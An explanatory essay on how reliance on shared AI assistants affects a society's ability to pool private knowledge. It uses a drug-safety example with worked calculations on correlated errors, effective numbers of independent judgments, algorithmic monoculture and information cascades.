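# Can a society that relies on AI assistants still pool what its members privately know?

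## What it means for a society to pool private knowledge

Social learning is the process by which people form beliefs partly from what they have seen themselves and partly from what others say and do. The theory dates to the eighteenth century and mostly concerns the problem of combining evidence when each member of a group has some that the others lack. The group would judge best if it could use all of that evidence at once. AI assistants such as ChatGPT change the setting of this problem. Many people now ask the same few systems, and developers train those systems on text people have written, some of it after asking an assistant.

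In December 1961 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, printed a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, about thalidomide, a new drug for morning sickness. Vandenbroucke's *Thalidomide* (2003) recounts McBride's report that one in five of the women who had used it in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child. One doctor's patients could hardly establish that the drug was the cause, but the printed letter let any other doctor who had delivered such a child connect the birth to the drug. Britain later overhauled its regulation of medicines, and it now runs a standing scheme for reports of suspected drug reactions.

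Suppose instead that every obstetrician of the time had consulted the same AI assistant. Each has seen one or two odd births and asks whether the drug could be the cause. The assistant's training text predates the births, so it answers that there is no known link. Some of the doctors put their cases down to chance and write nothing. But what the doctors have seen might also reach their colleagues faster, if the assistant suggests filing a report or finds a letter from a doctor on the other side of the world. Whether their observations are pooled seems to depend on what they do with the answer, what they write afterwards, and what the next assistant learns from it.

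### How many people ask

Many people already get information from AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes the survey's main findings. In the past week, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. A larger share, 57%, had seen or engaged with an AI answer in a search engine that week. When asked why they used AI, 64% cited speed and ease, and only 21% said its information was more reliable than other sources. Still, 75% of those who asked it factual questions trusted the answers.

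American figures are similar. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, a quarter of all adults used them daily, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% used chatbots to search for information. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, against about a quarter for Google's Gemini, so most American chatbot users share at least one source.

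It would help if people read the sources behind a chatbot's answer. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% from search. This gap overstates the difference, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news. Roughly four in nine of those users therefore say they click through regularly, though they may overstate how often they do.

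### Knowledge that nobody holds as a whole

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic account of why pooling is hard. In it, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning. He said planners assumed away the real difficulty, which was that the facts they needed existed only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in separate heads. Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a machine is standing idle, a warehouse has surplus stock, or a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty.

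Hayek thought that much of this knowledge could never reach a central authority in statistical form. Compiling a statistic means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. He saw prices as a way to convey this knowledge without anyone putting it into words. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know what happened.

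Part of Hayek's argument is weaker when applied to AI. Text can hold particulars that a statistic leaves out, and someone consulting an assistant can type in local facts and get an answer that takes them into account. But typing a fact into a private conversation does not by itself share it with anyone else, and a language model has no more access to facts that nobody writes down than the planner did. Hayek was also concerned with a wider problem, how millions of people fit their plans together, while most of the models discussed here describe how a group learns a single fact.

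### State, signals and the benchmark

In those models, the *state* is the unknown fact or quantity that people are trying to learn, such as whether a drug causes malformations, or in what share of pregnancies. A *private signal* is evidence about the state that one person has and others cannot see directly, such as the births a particular doctor has attended. The *public belief* is the probability of the state given only what everyone can see. In 1961 the public belief was roughly what a careful reader of the journals would have concluded, and McBride's letter changed it by making a private signal public.

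When the state is a quantity, *precision* measures the quality of a signal. It is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. Suppose one doctor has followed 100 women who took the drug and found 20 malformed births, while another has followed 50 and found 4. Their estimates are 20% and 8%. Precision here is proportional to the number of patients, so the first estimate deserves twice the weight of the second. The pooled estimate is then 16%, which matches the 24 cases among all 150 women. A plain average would give 14%, because it treats the two practices as equally informative.

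The *efficient benchmark* is the belief a society would hold if it pooled every private signal without loss. It is a standard for comparison and need not be achievable in practice; Hayek would have said that it isn't. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* to judge how AI affects social learning. In their model everyone's signal is equally informative, so the benchmark is the simple average of all signals. The *learning gap* is the distance between this benchmark and the belief the society finally settles on.

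### Adding up evidence

When the state is a yes-or-no matter, there is a convenient way to do the pooling. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes plain addition once probabilities are written as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A signal's contribution is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

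new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

Suppose the public thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug is harmful, and several doctors have each seen a run of births that is three times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe. Each doctor's observation adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds that the drug is harmful.

| Doctors' signals pooled | Log-odds | Probability that the drug is harmful |
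|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 90% |

A doctor whose patients all had healthy babies also has a signal, but it is evidence that the drug is safe. If that record is three times as likely when the drug is safe as when it is harmful, it subtracts 1.10 from the log odds that the drug is harmful.

Four doctors who never compare notes will each believe there is a 25% probability that the drug is harmful. If they then meet and average their opinions, they will agree on 25%, although their combined evidence supports 90%. To reach 90%, they need to add their evidence rather than average their beliefs. Adding is valid only if the signals are independent given the state, meaning that once we know whether the drug is harmful, one doctor's cases don't help predict another's. Two doctors reporting on the same patient fail this condition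 because they have only one signal between them.

### Condorcet's theorem

The same logic explains why large groups can be right much more often than their members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, it becomes more likely that most of them come up correct.

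The effect is strong even for mediocre judges. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 51 or more correct votes. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls roughly two standard deviations or more below average. With 11 such people, the majority is right 75% of the time.

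Each vote adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log-odds of the option it supports. If both options were initially equally likely, a one-vote margin (51–50) gives the winner a probability of only 60%, while a 21-vote margin (61–40) gives it a probability above 99.9%. A society that publishes only the winner therefore discards much of what its members knew.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that secret ballots don't guarantee it, because people who never influence one another may still have heard the same witness or learned the same method, and so tend to be right or wrong together. An assistant they all consult is another shared influence. In the extreme case, 101 people all repeat an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Each person is then more likely to be right than before, but the majority's chance of being right falls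 from 98% to 90%.

### Agreeing, being right, and keeping the evidence

Discussions of AI and collective knowledge often conflate three questions: whether people agree, whether they are right, and whether anyone could still work out what private information each person had.

Agreement is the weakest of these. In older models of failed social learning, stubborn people often cause the failure, and it is easy to see because disagreement persists. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which everyone converges on one belief that gives some people's signals too much weight. For example, suppose three people have equally good estimates of a drug's malformation rate of 9%, 12% and 18%. The efficient benchmark is the average, 13%. If the group gives the first estimate 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, all three people will agree on 11.4%, and the learning gap is 1.6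 percentage points.

The lopsided consensus may still be closer to the truth than the benchmark is. If the real rate is 11%, the consensus misses by 0.4 points and the benchmark by 2. This is luck. Over many such questions, the error variance of the lopsided average is 0.44 times that of a single estimate, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of how well a society pools knowledge.

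Signals are recoverable when other people can infer them from what someone has said, written or done. A doctor who announces a belief of 25%, when the public belief is known to be 10%, reveals the signal, because anyone can subtract the public log-odds from the doctor's and get 1.10. A doctor who merely goes on prescribing reveals much less, since beliefs of 10% and 25% might both lead to the same prescription. Information cascades, in which people rationally act alike whatever their private signals, arise from coarse choices like this. A doctor who passes on the assistant's 10% as a personal opinion reveals nothing about the signal, though someone willing to search the practice's case notes may still find it there. Keeping good case notes arguably does more to help a profession correct itself than agreement does.

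### The retraining loop

The *retraining loop* is the cycle in which people consult an AI and write text shaped by it, and that text trains the next AI. Private knowledge can be lost at each of the loop's five links.

The first link is consulting. The obstetrician with two odd births asks the assistant, which reports no known danger. The risk is *deference*, which means giving the answer so much weight that one's own signal has little or no effect on what one says or does. Colleagues who ask get much the same answer, so they share any error in it. A doctor who expects a ready answer may also stop keeping careful records, and then there is no signal to pool.

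The doctor then writes a discharge summary, a letter or a post in a professional forum. If it mentions the two births, readers can take them into account. If it instead repeats the assistant's view in the doctor's own words, readers see one more professional who thinks the drug is safe. Later doctors may follow what looks like a growing body of opinion, which can start a cascade.

Developers next collect the text. Some people publish far more than others, and Acemoglu and colleagues list several reasons why the training data may favour one group, such as that it generates more content or gets more engagement online. A prolific group's signals then count for more than their precision warrants. Double counting can also enter at this stage, because ten documents about one malformed birth can look much like ten documents about ten separate ones.

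During training, the model learns the patterns in the data its developers collected. A reaction that appears in only a handful of documents has little effect on the model, and it may disappear after several rounds of training on model-generated text. Researchers call this loss of variety and rare content *model collapse*.

In the last link, people consult an assistant again, and the new assistant's answers reflect what people wrote after talking to the old one. A doctor who wrote that the drug seemed safe because the old assistant said so now hears the same from the new one and may mistake it for independent confirmation. The doctor would then also be counting the same evidence twice.

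In Acemoglu and colleagues' simplified model of the loop, an AI repeatedly averages people's beliefs and people repeatedly move towards its output. Each person receives one private signal at the start and no outside evidence afterwards. This isolates the loop's effect on knowledge people already have, but it leaves out both the doctor who keeps seeing new patients and the doctor who has stopped looking for new evidence. Some current assistants also search the web while they answer, so they can pass on new information before they are retrained. A letter published in the morning can reach a colleague by the afternoon, and so can a page that another assistant wrote.

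## Shared errors and the number of independent judgments

An AI assistant can reduce what a society knows collectively even if nobody retrains it, because averaging people's opinions does not cancel a mistake they all took from the same answer. How much accuracy the average loses depends on how strongly people's errors are correlated.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n people each estimate a quantity. Each person's error averages zero over many such questions and has standard deviation σ, which measures its typical size. The correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

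The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. An average of m independent judgments would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of independent judgments*:

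effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for samples whose members resemble one another. If r is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Multiplying out n / [1 + (n − 1)r] ≤ 1/r gives nr ≤ 1 + nr − r, which simplifies to r ≤ 1 and is always true. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states the same ceiling for panels of AI judges.

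| Correlation r | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two people's errors would be almost impossible to notice, but it would reduce the effective size of a crowd of 1,000 by nine-tenths.

### A thousand doctors and one assistant

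Now suppose 1,000 doctors each estimate what percentage of patients a drug helps. Each goes by the patients in one practice, so their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They can also ask an AI assistant, whose error has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to theirs. (All the errors below are standard deviations.)

A doctor who wants the most accurate estimate should weight the two sources by precision. The assistant's precision is 1/25 and the doctor's is 1/100, so the assistant gets a weight of 0.8 and the doctor's own estimate gets 0.2. The variance of the doctor's new error is

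0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 100 = 16 + 4 = 20

which is a standard deviation of about 4.5, down from 10. For the average of all 1,000 new estimates, the second term shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the first does not shrink at all:

0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 100 / 1,000 = 16.004

The average is therefore off by about 4.0 points. Without the assistant it would have been off by 10/√1,000, or about 0.3. The assistant has improved every doctor's estimate but made the error in the profession's average nearly 13 times larger.

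Both are true because a doctor's own error greatly affects that doctor's estimate but barely affects the average, where 999 other errors offset it. The assistant's error is the same in every estimate, so nothing offsets it. In the formula, 16 of the 20 units of variance are now common to all the doctors, so their errors correlate at 0.8 and their estimates together are equivalent to 1.25 independent judgments.

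| Weight on the assistant | One doctor's error | Error of the 1,000-doctor average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The assistant's answer is as good as the average of four doctors' estimates, because (10/5)² = 4. Someone who could see all 1,000 doctors' estimates would give it 4/1,004 of the weight, or 0.4%. Each doctor reasonably gives it 80%, because each has only one estimate to compare it with.

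Which error matters depends on who uses the estimates. The assistant helps a patient whose doctor decides alone, but it harms anyone who relies on the doctors' combined opinion, such as a committee that surveys them before writing a guideline. If nobody was ever going to combine the estimates, nobody would have achieved the error of 0.3, so the assistant brings a benefit and no loss.

### Subtracting the assistant's answer

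The doctors' private signals are hidden in their reports, but they still exist. Say the drug really helps 60% of patients, the assistant's answer is 65%, and the doctors' own estimates average 60%. Their reports will average 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 60 = 64%. An observer who knows the assistant's answer and the weight can undo the mixing:

own estimate = (report − 0.8 × 65) / 0.2

For the average, this gives (64 − 52) / 0.2 = 60%. The same calculation works for individuals, so a doctor who reports 62% must have started from 50%. The recovered average is as accurate as it would have been if the doctors had never consulted the assistant.

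This gives the wrong answer if the observer misjudges the weight. Assuming 0.75 instead of 0.8 gives 61%, which is still much better than 64%. The observer can estimate the weight from the spread of the reports. Unaided doctors differ by about 10 points and these reports differ by about 2, which suggests that each doctor gave their own estimate a fifth of the weight. This works only if the doctors all use roughly the same weight. Those whose own estimates are far from the assistant's may lose confidence and defer more, which would make the most surprising signals the hardest to recover.

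It also fails if nobody recorded the assistant's answer. Reports averaging 64% could come from an answer of 65% and own estimates of 60%, or from an answer of 60% and own estimates of 80%. A second group of doctors who relied on the assistant less would help distinguish these cases. If they gave the assistant's answer and their own estimates equal weight, reported 62.5% on average, and had patients similar to the first group's, only the first combination would fit both groups. But most conversations are private, and assistants' answers change with the wording of the question and the version of the model, so there may be no single answer to solve for.

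Yes-or-no reports are worse still. Suppose a survey asks only whether the drug helps more than half of patients. Without the assistant, about 84% of the doctors would say yes, and a statistician who knew how much their estimates vary could work back from that share to 60%. With the assistant, all of them would say yes, because even a doctor whose own patients suggested 0% would arrive at 0.8 × 65 = 52%. The survey results would then contain no information about the doctors' patients for a statistician to recover.

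### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. The usual worry was that a shared algorithm would do well in normal times but fail everywhere at once after a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock, and much of the later work starts from its model.

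In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would do better if neither did.

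The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, because the first firm has already hired the top one. The second firm's own evaluator would rank the candidates independently. When the evaluator and the algorithm are equally accurate but disagree about the best candidate, the evaluator's first choice is on average better than the algorithm's second. An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the evaluators doesn't make up for this difference.

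The damage may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. Hiring differs from pooling evidence because the firms compete for candidates and nobody averages their rankings. But in both the hiring model and the doctors' case, each party sensibly picks the better tool and the group ends up worse off.

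### Do several models give several opinions?

Consulting different models helps people avoid a shared error only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. Because good models will agree on right answers anyway, the paper compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

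Models from the same company overlapped more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. However, random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably fall for the same ones.

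*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme figure from a test of 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may overstate the overlap, because if the average includes questions that only one model missed, each would count as perfect agreement. Some of the hardest questions also referred to a document the models did not have.

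A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84% of the time, which beat the average model (75%) but not the best one (91%). If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time. So Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively knew the answers doesn't follow from that result.

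### How many judgments a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the models called the pair a contradiction and the annotators did not, so part of the correlation may reflect the models' stricter idea of what a contradiction is.

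Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random variation between attempts. The average error made up about 91% of the variance. Thirty attempts by one model were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the attempts had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

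Answers from different models in that study had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them were worth only 1.65 independent answers. These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, but larger models do not look more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77.

Now suppose the 1,000 doctors split themselves evenly among ten assistants, each with an error of 5 points. If the assistants' errors were independent, the error of the doctors' average would fall from 4.0 points to 1.3. If the assistants' errors had a correlation of 0.59, it would fall only to 3.2.

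Majority votes have a similar limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treat each vote as the result of an underlying score, part of which all the models share. If each model is right with probability p and the scores correlate at ρ, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

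Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that value, models that are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time as a majority, however many of them voted.

### What a second model adds

Mixing models helps somewhat. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of three small models estimate the number of disks in a jar from photographs, then discuss their estimates in a chat until they agreed. When the three came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the squared error of their consensus was 16% lower than that of their averaged first guesses. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the discussion. The same pattern held when the models rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

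Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest why the copies gained nothing. In their study, debate among copies of a model removed 93% of the disagreement but left the shared error unchanged. Debate can correct random errors that only some copies make, but when every copy makes the same error, none can correct the others.

The best single model still beat the mixed groups in three of the four kinds of task that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried. But the best model was Google's for the jars and football forecasts and Anthropic's for the papers, which a user could not have known beforehand. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the same models in separate teams, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the most accurate model. Mixing is therefore sensible for someone who cannot tell which model is best.

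A second model from another family is also a weak check on the first. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activations of 15 open models to infer which claims each model accepted as true. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But both models in a pair accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, almost as often as the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the activations, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

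The reason is that two models can be wrong together by coincidence. If each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

When each model's error rate, p, is 20%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing p to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

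Someone who consults many similar AI models will see them agree more often than independent advisers would, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 when the correlation between their underlying scores is 0.2, and about once in 66 when it is 0.5. At least two advisers dissent from the rest on 95% of questions if errors are independent, but on only 63% at a correlation of 0.5.

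### When a shared error is worth accepting

Nobody would poll 1,000 people on the square root of 7,000 with a calculator at hand. An AI that is far more accurate than the pooled crowd is worth its shared error, and the condition for this is fairly simple. Let k be the number of people whose average would be as accurate as the AI, and m the crowd's effective number of independent judgments. If everyone gives the AI the individually best weight, k/(k + 1), the variance of the crowd's average goes from σ²/m to

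σ² × (k + 1/m) / (k + 1)²

This is an improvement exactly when k is greater than m − 2. For a large crowd of independent people, that means the AI must be about as accurate as all of them pooled. In the doctors' case, k is 4 and m is 1,000, so the assistant would need an error below about 0.32 points instead of 5. With an error of 0.2 points, it would be as accurate as 2,500 independent doctors pooled, and deferring to it would improve the doctors' average as well as their individual estimates.

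An AI that outperforms the typical person can still be less accurate than a group of people. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, compared GPT-4o with thousands of people on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. GPT-4o scored 90% and the average person 71%. Pooling independent answers by taking the most popular one raised accuracy to 99.8% for groups of people and 95.9% for groups of GPT-4o runs. Adding GPT-4o's votes to the people's did not lower accuracy, since people had voted before seeing its answers. The test may favour human groups, because the right answer depends partly on what emotion people see in a face.

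The example of the 1,000 doctors overstates the accuracy of people's average judgment, because it assumes that their errors are completely independent. Real people's errors are correlated, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 doctors are worth only five independent judgments, and their unaided average is off by 4.5 points. An assistant worth four doctors now passes the test. If the doctors all give it a weight of 0.8, the error of their average falls to 4.1. A weight of about 0.45 would reduce it to 3.3, so they still defer too much, but they do better than if they had ignored the assistant.

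This calculation still assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the doctors'. Doctors may share errors because they read the same journals, and if the assistant's developers trained it on those journals, it probably shares some of those errors. The gain would then be smaller.

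## Information cascades with and without an AI adviser

The 1,000 doctors in the last section all gave their estimates at once. More often people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people did but not what they knew. Private knowledge can then go unused even if everyone is rational and wants the right answer, and no two people share an error.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates a cascade with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each of 100 people also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. But the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and picks A. The second person's tip favours B, which cancels the tip that the first person must have had, so the second person falls back on the initial 51% and also picks A. The second person would have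 picked A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

The second person sensibly joined the first, but this deprived the other 98 people of a useful tip. Banerjee calls this harm to others a *herd externality*.

### A lead of two

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed a simpler model, which most later work uses. It can be applied to doctors who decide in turn whether to prescribe a new drug that is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each doctor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the signals are independent given the truth. Each doctor also sees all the earlier decisions, and prescribes the drug if this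 evidence makes it more likely to be safe than harmful. If the evidence is evenly balanced, doctors are assumed to follow their own signal.

The first doctor has only their own signal and follows it. The second can infer that signal from the first doctor's decision. If the two signals agree, the second doctor follows both, and if they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second doctor follows their own. The first two decisions therefore both reveal the doctors' signals.

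If those two decisions differ, they cancel out, and the third doctor is in the same position as the first. If both doctors prescribed, the third knows of two signals that the drug is safe and has at most one that it is harmful, so the third prescribes regardless. The fourth doctor realises this and ignores the third decision, so the fourth and every later doctor can learn only the same two signals from earlier decisions. An information cascade starts as soon as one option leads by two decisions, and nothing in the model can end it.

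To find how often the cascade is right, take the doctors two at a time. Both signals are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they cancel and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree is therefore right with probability

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, derive the same formula by treating the lead as a random walk that stops at plus or minus two. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population. On average, only 3.4 doctors reveal their signals, and the chance that ten doctors decide without starting a cascade is about 1.3%. A million doctors deciding in turn would eventually be right about as often as the majority in a secret ballot of five. If 101 of them voted secretly, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

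The rule for ties affects long-run accuracy. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, a doctor with balanced evidence tosses a coin, and long-run accuracy falls to 0.753. The second doctor may then agree with the first only because of a coin toss, so a cascade can rest on a single signal. The own-signal rule used here favours learning, and Banerjee chose a similar one to minimise herding.

### An AI verdict that everyone sees first

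The model can be extended so that every doctor sees the same AI verdict on the drug before deciding, with the AI's errors unrelated to the doctors' errors. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this extension for the labels that social media platforms attach to doubtful news stories.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. In log-odds, its verdict has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, while a doctor's signal has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the first doctor's signal contradicts the AI, the difference of 0.54 still favours the AI, which has a 63% probability of being right. The first doctor therefore follows the AI whatever their signal, so their decision reveals nothing about that signal. This leaves the second doctor in the same position, and everyone repeats the AI's verdict. Long-run accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.845 without the AI.

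The verdict of an AI that is right 65% of the time is worth only 0.62, so the first doctor follows the private signal even if it contradicts the AI. If the first doctor agrees with the AI, the public evidence rises to 0.62 + 0.85 = 1.47. No single signal can outweigh that, so a cascade starts. If the first doctor disagrees, the public evidence falls to 0.62 − 0.85 = −0.23, and the second doctor also follows the private signal. If the second doctor disagrees with the AI too, the evidence falls to −1.08 and a cascade starts against the AI. If the second doctor agrees with the AI, the evidence returns to its starting value of 0.62.

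Let x be the probability that the cascade is right when the AI is right. The first doctor agrees with the AI with probability 0.7, which settles the matter. With probability 0.3 × 0.7, the first disagrees and the second agrees, and everything starts again. So

x = 0.7 + 0.21x, which gives x = 0.7 / 0.79 ≈ 0.886

When the AI is wrong, the doctors need two correct signals in a row to overturn it. If y is the probability that they do,

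y = 0.49 + 0.21y, which gives y = 0.49 / 0.79 ≈ 0.620

Overall accuracy is 0.65 × 0.886 + 0.35 × 0.620 ≈ 0.793.

| Doctor's place in line | No AI | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 2nd | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| 3rd | 78% | 80% | 77% |
| 5th | 82% | 80% | 79% |
| Long run | 84% | 80% | 79% |

The more accurate AI helps the first four doctors and harms everyone from the fifth onwards. It increases the expected number of correct decisions in a line of up to 11 doctors and reduces it in a longer line. The harm is hard to notice from experience because someone who tests the AI on a few doctors, or compares it with a doctor working alone, will find that it helps.

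The weaker AI does harm even though it gives the doctors extra evidence and they use it correctly. A cascade normally needs a lead of two signals, but the AI's verdict takes the place of one of them and is less reliable than the signal it replaces. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that releasing public information before the first decision can leave some people worse off.

Long-run accuracy therefore doesn't rise steadily with the AI's accuracy:

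| AI's accuracy | Do any doctors use their own signals? | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The first few | 84.5% |
| 55% | The first few | 76.6% |
| 65% | The first few | 79.3% |
| 69% | The first few | 80.4% |
| 71% | None | 71% |
| 80% | None | 80% |
| 90% | None | 90% |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 69% to 71% lowers the doctors' accuracy by nine percentage points, because the AI is then accurate enough that they stop using their own signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues found the same effect with a human leader. If everyone else is equally well informed, everyone from the third person onwards does better when the first person is slightly less informed than the others, rather than slightly better informed.

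In this model, an AI that everyone sees first has to be more accurate than the herd it replaces (84.5%), not just more accurate than an individual (70%). Lu and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing following an AI outright with treating it as weaker evidence than one's own impression. Doctors who gave the 80% AI less weight than their own impressions would be right 83% of the time in the long run. The threshold rises to 94% if locking in an AI's error does three times as much harm as overturning a correct verdict.

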